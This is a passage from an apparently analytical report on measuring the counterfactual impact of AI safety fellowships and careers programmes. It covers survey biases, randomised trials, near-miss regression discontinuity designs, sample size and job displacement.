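It is unclear whom this percentage describes, but it probably covers only the roughly 49 respondents who had published something. If it covered all 72, it would represent 56 people, which is more than had published. Among the 49, it represents about 38 people, or 53% of all respondents and about a quarter of the alumni MATS was trying to reach.

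Pooling "possibly" with "probably" creates a larger uncertainty. Suppose people who say "possibly" mean a 20% chance and people who say "probably" mean 70%. MATS would then have caused about eight people's publications if all 38 said "possibly", and about 27 if all 38 said "probably". The actual number lies somewhere between, and MATS could narrow the range by publishing the two counts separately.

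Alumni also reported effects on timing and quality. Ten per cent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% by one to six months, and 8% said the quality was much higher. A yes-or-no question could easily miss these effects. The respondent who founded Timaeus, a research organisation, thought something like its agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. A year could matter a lot if important decisions about AI are made soon.

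The same form shows how hard people find such questions. One respondent, who had organised two conferences, answered that probably no version would have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped up the outcome by less than six months, and that MATS had sped it up by more than six months. They may have meant different answers for different conferences. If not, an evaluator could not turn these replies into a single estimate of what would have happened without MATS.

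There is less evidence about jobs, which are closer to the Δp in the formula. MATS asked people who had got past a first interview how the programme had helped, and 8% said it had not contributed. Others said it had improved their skills or given them achievements that employers could recognise. A programme can help an application succeed without being necessary, so these answers do not show that the remaining 92% would have failed without MATS.

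### How the answers go wrong

Career changes are slow, so people have to remember what they were planning years earlier. Staff at 80,000 Hours estimated that people take about two years on average from first hearing of the organization to making an important change. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey had first come across effective altruism in 2015, on average, five years before the survey. For example, an AI policy researcher might have been planning to become a lawyer when she first read an article about AI policy. Years later, she has to remember how firm that plan was. If she now finds law dull, she may forget that she was already considering giving up the plan, and give the article too much credit.

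Open Philanthropy found direct signs that answers depend on what people recall. Its staff examined 50 respondents in detail. About 20% of them had named one organisation, work or forum among their top factors, but later ranked it below another that had not been among those factors. Local groups came first or joint first on the measures that used open answers, and fourth or seventh on those that used the list. Neither format is clearly more accurate, because a list can remind people of something important they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to credit something just because it is listed.

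A wish to please may explain the biggest discrepancy in that survey. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely. It had sent the survey and paid people for their time, it could see who had written each answer, and it was a major funder of the field. Its staff advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking. They pointed out that some respondents might also have been crediting it for other organisations it funded, so a wish to please is probably not the whole explanation.

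Gratitude can have the same effect, even when people aren't thinking about future grants. Staff at Open Philanthropy suspected that people who find it hard to say whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer based on whether they like it instead. The 2014 survey at 80,000 Hours was vulnerable to this because 18% of those who reported plan changes had worked for, volunteered for or donated to the organisation. Having someone outside the programme collect the answers and remove the names before staff read them should reduce the pressure to be kind.

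Surveys of successful people also miss anyone the programme put off. Suppose a fellowship leads ten people into AI safety work and drives away ten others who would have stayed. Its net effect on numbers is zero, but a survey of people working in AI safety would reach only the first ten, so the fellowship would look like a great success. Rose acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's respondents were mainly success stories and that people who had turned away completely would not be among them. For almost every influence, less than 10% of the impact respondents reported was negative, but a funder cannot infer from this how often those influences did harm.

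MATS asked respondents whether the programme had made any outcome worse. One called the experience slightly negative overall and said it had slowed their involvement and made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. Another thought they might have become a better engineer if they had stayed in their old job. To its credit, MATS published these answers, but people with bad experiences may have been less willing to fill in a long form about the programme.

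People do not know what would otherwise have happened to them, even if they remember perfectly and have no wish to please. A fellow who sincerely says she would still be a software engineer without MATS cannot know whether another fellowship would have accepted her the following year, or whether a friend would have recommended her for a job. About a fifth of the fellows in Clay's dataset had attended more than one fellowship, which suggests that some people have several ways into the field. People can also make the opposite error and assume they would have entered the field eventually when they would have given up.

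The phrase "without the programme" is also ambiguous. A participant might imagine that they had been rejected while everyone else attended as usual, or that the programme had never existed. In the second case, their collaborators, mentors and future employer might not have been there. One MATS respondent wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If that is right, anyone who later took a job at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, might owe that job to MATS, even if they never applied to the programme. A survey should specify which situation to imagine.

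Self-reports can be double counted, as placements can, because one person may give full credit to several organisations. In the 2022 user survey, 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans. Someone might discover AI safety through a university group, read 80,000 Hours, take a BlueDot course and then join MATS. If each step was necessary for the next, she can truthfully tell all four that she would not have her job without them.

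People sometimes divide the credit among their influences themselves. According to 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), 39 people who had changed plans and were pursuing high earnings so they could donate expected to give more than £2.5 million over three years. They attributed £700,000 of this (about 28%) to 80,000 Hours. Dividing donations this way avoids counting the same pound twice, as long as the shares each donor assigns to their influences add up to no more than 100%. The shares do not show how much a donor would have given without one of those influences.

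These errors can bias a survey in either direction, so no standard discount would correct every survey. Gratitude, leading questions and the absence of people who left usually make a programme look better. But people also forget conversations and books, which makes some influences look weaker than they were. The former evaluation lead at 80,000 Hours thought its case studies captured only a small fraction of its impact.

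### Measuring the error

Someone could give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent answers may still be inaccurate. To measure accuracy, an evaluator needs a separate estimate of what would have happened without the programme.

A randomised trial could check how accurate people's answers are. Suppose a fellowship has 200 equally good applicants for 100 places and fills the places by lottery. Two years later, 50 of those admitted hold relevant roles, compared with 35 of those who lost the lottery, so the fellowship has raised the rate by about 15 percentage points. Now suppose that 30 of those 50 fellows say they would not have reached such a role without the fellowship. Judging by their answers, the effect was 30 points, twice what the lottery found.

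The evaluator could then halve the self-reported figures for similar cohorts. He should be cautious about applying the same correction elsewhere, because graduates of a three-month fellowship and readers of a website may differ in how they misjudge what they would have done otherwise. With only 100 people in each group, chance alone could move the measured effect by many points. Pooling several cohorts would make the correction much more reliable.

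Evaluators could also use the lottery to test how well people predict what they would do without a place. Everyone could write down their prediction before the draw. If most losers who predicted that they would stay in their old jobs had entered AI safety two years later, evaluators would have good reason to doubt the same prediction from the winners. Programmes without lotteries can also ask for these predictions on the application form, although the applicants they reject will differ from those they admit.

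### What only participants know

Even so, participants know things that an outsider cannot see. A public profile may show that someone left a bank in May and joined an AI policy institute in September. It will not show whether she had accepted the institute's offer before she started a fellowship in June, in which case the fellowship probably did not cause the move. Nor will it show whether she turned down a promotion after talking to a mentor at the fellowship, in which case it may well have.

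Self-reports can also reveal effects that no feasible comparison would detect, and they are often the only evidence available. In the 2014 survey, 22 of the people who reported plan changes said that reading online content was the only significant cause. Their reading produced no applications or admission scores to use in a comparison. An experiment that withheld a public article from a random group would be difficult to run, and would need a very large sample if only one reader in several thousand changed career.

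Rare successes are another reason to ask. If one MATS participant founds an organisation that later hires dozens of people, that could outweigh everything else the cohort does. A comparison of average placement rates would count the founder as one person in a relevant role. Rose similarly thought it worth knowing that something had meaningfully affected respondents, even if only five said so, because each one's career might do so much good.

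Participants can also say which part of a programme helped. In the MATS survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. A trial comparing admitted and rejected applicants might show that MATS works, but it would not show whether the organisers should spend more on mentors or on housing people together.

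The case for asking people is strongest when they report facts and weakest when they estimate probabilities. A fellow can reliably report which jobs she applied for, what offers she had and when she decided, but she is much worse at judging whether an employer who never interviewed her would have hired her. If a survey asks for dates, applications and offers first, and for an overall probability only at the end, an evaluator can check the probability against those facts. If a fellow says there was a 90% chance that she would never have worked in AI safety without the programme, but also reports an offer from an AI safety organisation before it began, the offer is better evidence than her estimate.

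## Comparing participants with people who did not take part

To estimate Δp without asking anyone to guess, an evaluator can compare the success rates of participants and similar people who did not take part. The estimate is the difference between the two rates, and it is right only if, without the programme, participants would have done no better than the comparison group.

A randomised trial, which selects participants by lottery from the applicants, gives the most credible comparison. Chance should make the two groups about equal in ability, ambition and connections, as well as in qualities that nobody recorded.

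Most programmes choose applicants by merit, but a merit ranking can also produce a fair comparison. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Someone with 69 is probably much like someone with 70, yet only one of them gets in. If the share who later hold relevant roles rises gradually with the score and then jumps at 70, the programme probably caused the jump. This is a regression discontinuity design, and its simplest version fits the equation

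**y = a + τA + b(s − c) + e**

Here y is 1 if the applicant later holds a relevant role and 0 otherwise, A is 1 if the programme admitted them, s is their score, c is the cutoff and e is everything else that affects the outcome. The slope b measures how much the chance of holding a relevant role rises with score, regardless of admission. The jump, τ, is the estimate of Δp for people near the cutoff.

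If success rates rise with application scores, simply comparing admitted and rejected applicants can greatly overstate the programme's effect. Suppose the success rate among rejected applicants rises by one percentage point for each point of score, reaching 39% at a score of 69. Among admitted applicants, it starts at 55% at a score of 70 and rises at the same rate. The average success rate is then 25 percentage points higher for applicants who scored 70 to 79 than for those who scored 60 to 69, but 10 of those percentage points come from the higher scores and only 15 from the programme.

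Without a lottery or a cutoff, an evaluator can compare participants with matched controls, people outside the programme with similar degrees, ages and work histories. Motivation is much harder to match. In the MATS alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated may well have found another way into the field.

Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed instead of comparing their levels, which removes some of the difference between the groups. If attendees' involvement in a movement rises from 5 to 7 on some scale while non-attendees' rises from 4 to 5, the estimated effect is one point. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) used this method in a survey of attendees of EAGx conferences, regional meetings of the effective altruism movement. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference.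 But people often sign up for a conference when their interest is growing, so attendees might have become more involved anyway. Fodor and Tidmarsh did not use the conferences' admissions process, which could have supplied a better comparison.

None of the audited AI safety programmes had published such a comparison, so the closest evidence comes from careers advice for people who want to help animals.

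### Two trials of careers advice

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal advocacy, ran two randomised trials and reported them in 2021. One tested careers calls of about an hour, similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours. The other tested an online course of about nine weeks on animal advocacy, effective altruism and career planning. The organisation pre-registered both trials, filing its plans publicly in advance.

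The organisation invited 68 of the 134 people who applied for calls and emailed the other 66 to apologise that it could not provide the service. Of those invited, 62 had a call. The course had 321 applicants, of whom 161 received an invitation. Of those invited, 120 completed at least a tenth of the course and 42 completed all of it.

Where valid data existed, the analysis compared everyone invited to the course, including people who never started it, with everyone turned away. This is the right comparison because people who finish a nine-week course are likely to be more determined than those who drop out. The result therefore measures the effect of being invited, which will usually be smaller than the effect of finishing.

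Six months after applying, people in both groups answered questions about their attitudes, their career plans, what they had done about their careers, and how much good they now expected to do. The organisation gave these details of three differences in average scores:

| Service and measure | Invited minus control | Roughly what it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, career-related behaviour | 1.05 | One in ten more people reporting each of several steps, such as securing a new role |
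| Course, career plans | 0.67 | Two in ten more people making small changes to long-term plans, or one in ten making substantial ones |
| Calls, expected impact | 0.48 | One person in four moving up one step on the answer scale |

The scores are hard to convert into a Δp. "Career-related behaviour" included securing a role that the person thought would help animals, joining a directory of advocates, and having several in-depth conversations about career plans. Only the first resembles a placement. The organisation warned readers not to take the figures for individual steps literally, because few of those differences were statistically significant (too large to be easily explained by chance).

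Neither service appeared to change attitudes. This disappointed the organisation, although it pointed out that someone can find a better job without changing their values. The calls' effect on career plans was about as large as the course's, but it was not statistically significant. The organisation had predicted better results overall, but still found the differences "pretty impressive" if the services had caused them.

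### When one group stops answering

That condition is difficult to establish, because many people did not complete the second survey, and the dropout rate was higher in the control group than among those invited. Groups chosen by lottery are alike at the start, but they stop being alike if different kinds of people drop out of each. David Reinstein, who had commented on drafts of the study, argued that the services might have affected who answered. He recalled that the remaining groups also differed in traits recorded before the trial, which the services could not have changed.

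Different response rates in the two groups can distort the apparent effect. Suppose a trial invites 100 people and has 100 controls. Of the 80 invited people who answer the follow-up, 40 (50%) have changed their plans. Of the 60 controls who answer, 24 (40%) have changed theirs. The apparent effect is ten percentage points. But perhaps 20 of the invited people answered only because they had received the service, and their counterparts in the control group did not answer.

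One statistical method, which Reinstein suggested, removes 20 invited respondents so that the response rates match, then calculates the effect in the two extreme cases. It assumes that an invitation never makes anyone less likely to respond. If all 20 people removed had changed their plans, 20 of the remaining 60 (33%) did so, and the effect is minus 7 percentage points. If none of them had, 40 of the remaining 60 (67%) did so, and the effect is plus 27 points. We could not tell from a trial with this much unequal dropout whether the service helped or harmed.

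Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data from the two trials with different methods. It found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers ran further regressions and was somewhat reassured that the services had caused the differences, though Reinstein would have been more tentative. The trials were too small for the reanalysis to show that the services failed. If 10% of controls and 20% of those invited to a call really had found new roles, a study would need about 200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, three times as many as the trial had.

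Testing several outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. With four measures in each of two trials, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three even if neither service had any effect, assuming the measures were independent. They were probably related, which lowers the risk somewhat.

The organisation also looked up applicants on LinkedIn in late July and early August 2021, 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, and compared their roles with those they held at the start. It called the results for both services promising. Unlike a survey, this check does not depend on who responds, and applicants cannot adjust their answers to please anyone. But judging the roles was subjective, and the organisation thought most people had not had enough time to act on new plans. Reinstein wanted it to repeat the check later with a rater who did not know which group each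 person was in. He also suggested paying people enough that nearly everyone would answer another survey.

The trials cannot show which service is better. The organisation guessed that the course was slightly more cost-effective, because the calls took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant. But people chose which service to apply for, and those who wanted a call tended to know more about effective altruism already. To compare the two, the organisation would have had to randomly assign a single pool of applicants to either the course or a call.

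Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) used the course trial to roughly estimate its impact in 2021. From 2022, it based its estimates on interviews with participants who had found relevant roles. Interviews can supply details that a trial misses, but they have the weaknesses of self-reported counterfactuals.

### A near-miss study for AI fellowships

In her 2026 audit, Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity study, which would need no lottery. AI safety programmes already have much of what it requires, because they score applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details.

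The study would begin by defining success. She suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, and publication as a second one. She recommended publicly registering these definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data.

People who applied for a fellowship did not agree to let researchers study their careers, so the programmes would need to ask past applicants for consent or document why they have a legitimate interest in the research. The researchers would work with coded records and would not report on any individual. For future rounds, a consent box on the application form would be enough.

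Next, the researchers would collect the scores of people on both sides of the admission cutoff and look up what they did afterwards. LinkedIn and conference proceedings would cover much of this, so nobody would have to answer a survey. Ideally, whoever classifies the careers would not know who had been admitted, so someone else would first have to remove the fellowship from each profile.

Finally, the researchers would estimate the jump in outcomes at the admission cutoff, combining several programmes to get enough people. If there were still too few, Thomas-Walters would simply compare admitted applicants with near-misses, without adjusting for how outcomes vary with application scores. Some of the gap between the two groups might then be a selection effect.

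Fellows may be more likely than near-misses to describe their work publicly as AI safety. This could bias the comparison, because the study would miss more successes below the cutoff than above it. The comparison could also be biased if staff raised the scores of applicants they favoured to get them past the cutoff. An unusual cluster of scores just above the cutoff would suggest this, as would a sudden difference at the cutoff in applicants' earlier publications or experience.

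Some programmes have no single admission cutoff. Ryan Kidd says mentors, not staff, have the final say on who joins MATS. Researchers could rank each mentor's applicants separately and align the rankings at each mentor's cutoff. But if mentors chose partly on interviews that the scores do not reflect, applicants just above and just below a cutoff might differ in ways the study could not correct for.

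Near-misses may also get into another fellowship or be accepted when they reapply. Suppose 90% of people offered a place take it up, 15% of near-misses later attend a similar fellowship, and the two groups' success rates differ by 12 percentage points. The offer raised attendance by 75 percentage points, so the estimated effect of attending is 12 ÷ 0.75, or 16 percentage points. This correction assumes that an offer affects careers only through attendance.

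A commenter on the audit distrusted retrospective studies because a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was good. Public registration doesn't fully prevent that, since staff could look at the data before they register. It would be safer for a group of programmes to commit together to publishing the results and give the scores to someone outside the programmes.

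### How much a ranking tells you

Near-miss studies are most convincing when small differences in score mean little. Thomas-Walters cites ratings that a writer called LawrenceC collected from a senior researcher. The senior researcher looked back on 60 junior AI safety researchers and compared early impressions of their promise with later ones. On a ten-point scale, the average rating changed by 0.05, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The senior researcher had initially rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average".

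If the changes were independent and followed a bell curve, two people who started half a point apart would have about a 40% chance of swapping places, and two people who started three points apart would have about a 6% chance. The early ratings would then separate strong candidates from weak ones fairly well, but would be little help in ranking people with similar ratings. These estimates rely on one person's recollections, so the true error could be larger or smaller.

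Organisers of Yale University's effective altruism group tested whether their interview scores predicted later involvement, after noticing that a few people they had barely admitted became extremely involved. For each of four cohorts of an introductory fellowship between spring 2019 and summer 2020, they ranked fellows by interview score and by later involvement, then compared the rankings. The correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

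These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The organisers ranked at most 17 people in a cohort, and the 95% confidence interval for spring 2019 ran from −0.75 to 0.5, which doesn't rule out a useful link between scores and involvement. They also had results only for the people they admitted. As a reader pointed out, height barely predicts pay among professional basketball players, but teams are still right to choose tall players. The Yale scores might similarly have screened out unsuitable applicants well but failed to rank the rest. A near-miss study could use such scores even if they did predict success over the whole range, because it only needs applicants with neighbouring scores to be similar.

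Scores may also mean different things from one round to the next. A commenter with experience of technical hiring described a panel whose members had different ideas of a strong candidate, though this wasn't visible in their combined scores. Where two people scored the same application, programmes can easily check for this by comparing the scores. Disagreement makes the ranking worse at finding talent, but it does not bias a regression discontinuity if the final score still decides who gets in.

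### Near-misses in science and business

Researchers in other fields have used cutoffs this way. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied researchers who had applied for Dutch grants soon after their doctorates. Over the next eight years, those just above the funding line collected more than twice as much research money as those just below it, a difference of €180,000. The study found no evidence that the winners did better later because of what they had achieved with the first grant, so winning itself seemed to be an advantage.

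An AI fellowship might work in the same way, by giving people a credential that employers recognise. That would raise a fellow's chance of getting a role without making them better at the work. A near-miss study of placements could not distinguish this effect from an improvement in skill.

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) found no evidence that money and office space alone improved the performance of new companies in the Start-Up Chile programme, but those that also received training in entrepreneurship did significantly better. An AI programme that offers mentoring or a funded extension to only some of its fellows could use a second cutoff to learn which part helps.

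### How many people a study needs

Small studies often miss real effects. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and count a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, and p̄ halfway between them, the number needed in each group is about

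**n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. A discontinuity study needs even more people than a lottery, because everyone above the cutoff has a higher score than everyone below it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between score and admission. For scores spread evenly around a cutoff in the middle, ρ² is three quarters, so the study needs about four times as many people as a lottery.

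| Success rates to tell apart | Lottery, people per group | Discontinuity, people on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 82 | About 330 |
| 50% and 35% | 170 | About 680 |
| 80% and 70% | 293 | About 1,170 |
| 77% and 70% | About 620 | About 2,500 |

The last row uses the result of a real study, in which researchers added training in using LinkedIn to a job-readiness programme. At the end of the programme, 77% of the people who received the training were employed, compared with 70% of the control group, and the difference lasted for at least a year. An effect of that size would be worthwhile for many programmes, but almost any study of a single AI fellowship would be too small to detect it.

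By Thomas-Walters's count, a MATS cohort has 60 fellows, one at ARENA has 30, and one at LASR Labs has 12 to 16. Even with a lottery, LASR Labs would need at least six cohorts to distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 60%. Pooling programmes would allow a larger study. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed shortages of talent in AI safety, estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. If every programme took part, and a quarter of the fellows had scored close enough to the admission line, the study would have 500 to 625 people above it. It could detect a jump of 20 percentage points at the line, but probably not one of ten. The pooled result would also be weak evidence about any single programme.

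A small study that reports its uncertainty can still be useful. Suppose 15 of 30 fellows and 12 of 30 near-misses hold relevant roles. The difference is ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −15 to +35. A funder would be wrong to conclude from this that the programme does nothing, since the result is also compatible with a very large effect. The result could be combined with those from later cohorts if they used the same definitions.

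### The people far above the line

Programmes may do most of their good through a few exceptional people, who are seldom borderline cases at admission. Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes raised this objection to the audit. They wrote that the 15th and 16th candidates for a bootcamp are about equally good, but that the organisers run it mainly for the best three participants, who may often achieve more than the other 12 together. A near-miss study would leave those three out of its comparison.

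Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may change more careers among applicants near the admission cutoff. She accepted that her design would not measure the programme's average effect on a cohort. The design can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

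Her reply is right about Δp, but a small Δp can still matter if the person would do enough good in the role. Suppose a fellowship raises a borderline applicant's chance of getting a relevant role by 20 percentage points and an outstanding applicant's by five. If the outstanding applicant would do ten times as much good in the role, admitting them achieves 2.5 times as much as admitting the borderline applicant.

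We don't know how often the people who eventually do best start near the admission cutoff. The ML4Good rater could not remember anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted who turned out to be among the top tenth. But bootcamps are small, and even if the ratings had no predictive value, ten cohorts of 15 people would have about a one in five chance of producing no such surprise. The LawrenceC ratings and the borderline Yale fellows suggest that surprises do happen, though the samples are small and Yale measured involvement in a student group, not success at work.

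### Getting there sooner

Kidd objected that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and does not expect to be the reason every one of them is hired. Measuring only where people end up could leave out the benefit of an earlier start entirely. If 80% of fellows and 80% of near-misses work in the field after three years, Δp at that point is zero. But if those fellows started eight months earlier on average than those near-misses, every 100 fellows have contributed about 53 extra years of work.

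Thomas-Walters pointed out that a threshold study can measure speed directly by recording how long each person takes to reach a first relevant role. Checking careers at several dates would also show whether people who just missed the threshold catch up with participants. Another commenter suggested following people for three to five years, which would help show whether any advantage is temporary or permanent.

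A head start matters most if important decisions come soon. If those decisions are ten years away and the applicants who were narrowly rejected have caught up by then, starting earlier may have made little difference.

### The effect of being turned down

Near-miss studies use rejected applicants to estimate what would have happened without the programme, but rejection can itself change a career. In the Dutch grants study, part of the gap arose because people who narrowly missed a grant applied less often for another. The Yale organisers knew of only about three people who became involved in their group after being turned down for the fellowship, and all three had reapplied and completed it.

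Suppose borderline applicants would have a 40% chance of getting a relevant role if the fellowship did not exist. Admission raises that chance to 50%, and rejection lowers it to 35%. A perfect near-miss study would find a 15-point gap between admitted and rejected applicants, although the fellowship raised the chances of those it admitted by only 10 points. For a funder considering paying for one more place, 15 points is still the right figure, because the extra person would otherwise be rejected.

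Judging the whole programme requires counting the harm to everyone it rejects. If nine people are rejected for every one admitted, and each loses five points, the total loss is 45 points, compared with a gain of ten for the person admitted. This is an extreme case because it assumes that rejection discourages everyone equally, which is unlikely, since many applicants will try elsewhere. But comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line cannot show how much of the gap between them comes from discouragement. Programmes could test this by randomly choosing some near-misses to receive useful feedback or an introduction to another organisation, and checking whether more of them stay in the field than other near-misses.

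People in the control groups of the animal advocacy trials received an apology that did not judge their ability, so rejection may have discouraged them less. Telling applicants that places are assigned by lottery should also soften rejection. One commenter proposed giving applicants who lost the lottery a certificate saying they were good enough for the cohort but did not win a place.

### Whether to use a lottery

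Another commenter, applying the standards of global health research, urged MATS to choose one intake at random from its best applicants. MATS would then learn how much it helps and in what ways, for example whether fellows get better jobs or only more jobs, or whether some move into work on AI capabilities.

Kidd thought the drawbacks of a lottery would be too great. He expects AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can, within a few years, so he believes every cohort matters. Mentors volunteer their time and want to work only with the best people, and he says strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Giving mentors slightly worse fellows might waste their time or drive them away. He also thought the results would come slowly and doubted that they would change many decisions.

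Thomas-Walters answered that urgency was a reason to prefer her retrospective design, which would make no cohort worse and require no mentor to take a fellow they had not chosen. Her design addresses most of Kidd's objections, but not the problem of sample size. A lottery could give the same precision with about a quarter as many people, and its result would not depend on the slope being correct.

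Whether a lottery is unfair to strong applicants depends on how reliable the ranking is. Supporters argued that the order among good candidates is mostly noise, so a draw with public rules treats them no worse than a panel does. Others worried that the best applicant might lose a place by chance at a critical point in their career.

A programme could avoid much of this by drawing lots only among applicants near the admission cutoff. For example, a programme with 100 places could admit the top 80 applicants as usual and fill the last 20 places by lottery from the next 40. On average, ten of the 20 lottery winners would have been admitted anyway, so only ten fellows in the cohort would change, and each would replace someone with a similar score. Mentors could still refuse applicants, as long as they did so before the draw.

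Each round would add 20 people to each group. One programme would need five rounds to distinguish 80% from 60%, but five programmes of that size could do it together in one round and have an answer 18 months after the draw. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, as in a regression discontinuity study.

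## Whether someone equally good would have filled the role

A fellowship can change someone's career without adding anything to the field. Suppose a banker becomes an analyst at an AI policy institute after a fellowship, and would have stayed at the bank without it. If the institute would otherwise have hired an equally good analyst from its shortlist, the fellowship did not improve the institute's work. The value of the placement then depends largely on what the other analyst does instead.

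Trials and near-miss studies estimate how much a programme changes its participants' careers, but not whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled their roles. None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published any evidence on this.

### What one placement adds

Three things determine how much a field gains when a fellow takes a post: how much better the fellow is than the next candidate, how long the post would otherwise have stood empty, and what the next candidate does instead. The total gain is

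**G = (q₁ − q₂)T + q₂w + a₂(T − w) − a₁T**

- T is how long the fellow stays in the post.
- w is the extra time the post would have stood empty without the fellow.
- q₁ and q₂ are the good that the fellow and the next candidate would each do per year in the post.
- a₂ is the good per year that the next candidate adds elsewhere.
- a₁ is the good per year that the fellow would have done without the programme.

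Suppose the fellow does 10 units of good a year for three years and would otherwise have done nothing useful for the field. Without the fellow, the employer would have taken three more months to hire the next candidate, who would have done 9 units a year. The fellow's better work is then worth 3 units and the earlier start 2.25. If the next candidate leaves the field, the placement adds 5.25 units, less than a fifth of the 30 that the fellow produces. If she instead spends the 2.75 years she would have been in the role on other work that adds 6 units a year, the total rises to 21.75.

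In this example, the next candidate's other work matters more than the quality gap and the delay combined. The formula for the whole chain from programme to outcome omits that work, because d only compares the fellow with whoever would otherwise have held the post.

a₂ is hard to estimate because the displaced candidate may take a job from a third person, who may take one from a fourth. If the field is short of posts and employers fill a fixed number, someone at the end of the chain ends up without one, and the field has no more people than before. The field gains a person if it is short of people, because someone in the chain can then take a post that would have stayed empty.

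### The gap between the best two candidates

Employers rarely publish how their candidates compared, but a simple model gives a rough idea of the quality gap. Suppose candidates' abilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the employer always picks the best. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the formula for the expected ability of the candidate ranked r among n, where rank 1 is the best:

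**E(r, n) = n! ÷ [(r − 1)!(n − r)!] × ∫ x (1 − Φ(x))^(r − 1) Φ(x)^(n − r) φ(x) dx**

Here x is ability in standard deviations from the average, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of people below x. The two powers are r − 1 and n − r because someone who ranks r has r − 1 candidates above them and n − r below.

In a larger pool of candidates, the best one tends to be better, but the gap between the best and the second-best tends to be smaller. The best of 10 candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the second-best is 1.00, a gap of 0.54. With 100 candidates, the averages are 2.51 and 2.15, a gap of 0.36. On most IQ tests, where a standard deviation is 15 points, those gaps would be about eight points and five.

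Real employers make mistakes when they rank candidates, which shrinks the gap further. If an employer's ranking has a correlation of ρ with how well people would do the job, the expected gap in performance is multiplied by ρ.

| Candidates | Gap with perfect selection | Gap if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.5 may be realistic. Żurek wrote in her review of talent shortages that even the best ways of assessing candidates are only moderately correlated with job performance. With a correlation of 0.5, the runner-up among 10 candidates would have about a two in five chance of being the better hire.

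In the model with perfect selection, adding a tenth ordinary candidate raises the expected ability of the person hired by only 0.05 standard deviations, because the newcomer has a one in ten chance of being the best and would then beat the runner-up by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. A programme can add much more if its graduates are stronger than the people who would apply anyway.

A small gap in ability may mean a large gap in results. If each extra standard deviation of ability doubles what someone achieves, a person 0.54 standard deviations ahead achieves about 45% more, and a person 1.13 ahead achieves more than twice as much. So replaceability should matter least for jobs that only one or two people could do well.

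### A French experiment on displacement

Labour economists have measured what happens to the people who lose out. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013) examined a French programme that gave intensive help with finding work to graduates under 30 who had been out of stable work for at least six months. Private agencies gave each of them a caseworker, and the government paid the agencies partly by results.

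The researchers divided 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly chose one area where nobody would be offered help, and others where 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the eligible jobseekers would be. They then randomly chose who in each area would get the offer. This let them compare people without an offer in areas that had the programme with people in areas that had none. If the programme had only moved jobs from one person to another, people without an offer in the programme areas would have done worse.

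After eight months, among people who had no job at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But the people not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas with no programme. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from harm to the comparison group. The net gain from an offer was about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

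Only about a third of those offered help accepted it, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who took part. For every 1,000 participants, 36 had a stable job because of the programme. The same areas had about 2,300 other eligible jobseekers per 1,000 participants, and an estimated 48 of them lost out on a stable job because of the programme. An ordinary trial within each area would have shown a gain of 57 jobs per 1,000 participants, without detecting the displacement.

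These estimates are imprecise. The loss of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level, and a net effect of zero lies well within the margin of error, so the study does not show that the programme destroyed jobs. If jobseekers were competing for the same posts, displacement should have increased with the share of them offered help, but it did not clearly do so. The researchers thought the sample might be too small to detect this, since eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average. The harm fell mainly on men, and the researchers had no solid explanation for that. They also cited an evaluation of a British programme for young unemployed people that found no significant displacement.

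Displacement depended most clearly on the state of the labour market. In areas of high unemployment during the recession that began in 2008, participants gained while eligible people without help lost 7.7 points. Elsewhere, the loss was not statistically significant. By 12 months after the offer, the benefit to those offered help had disappeared everywhere.

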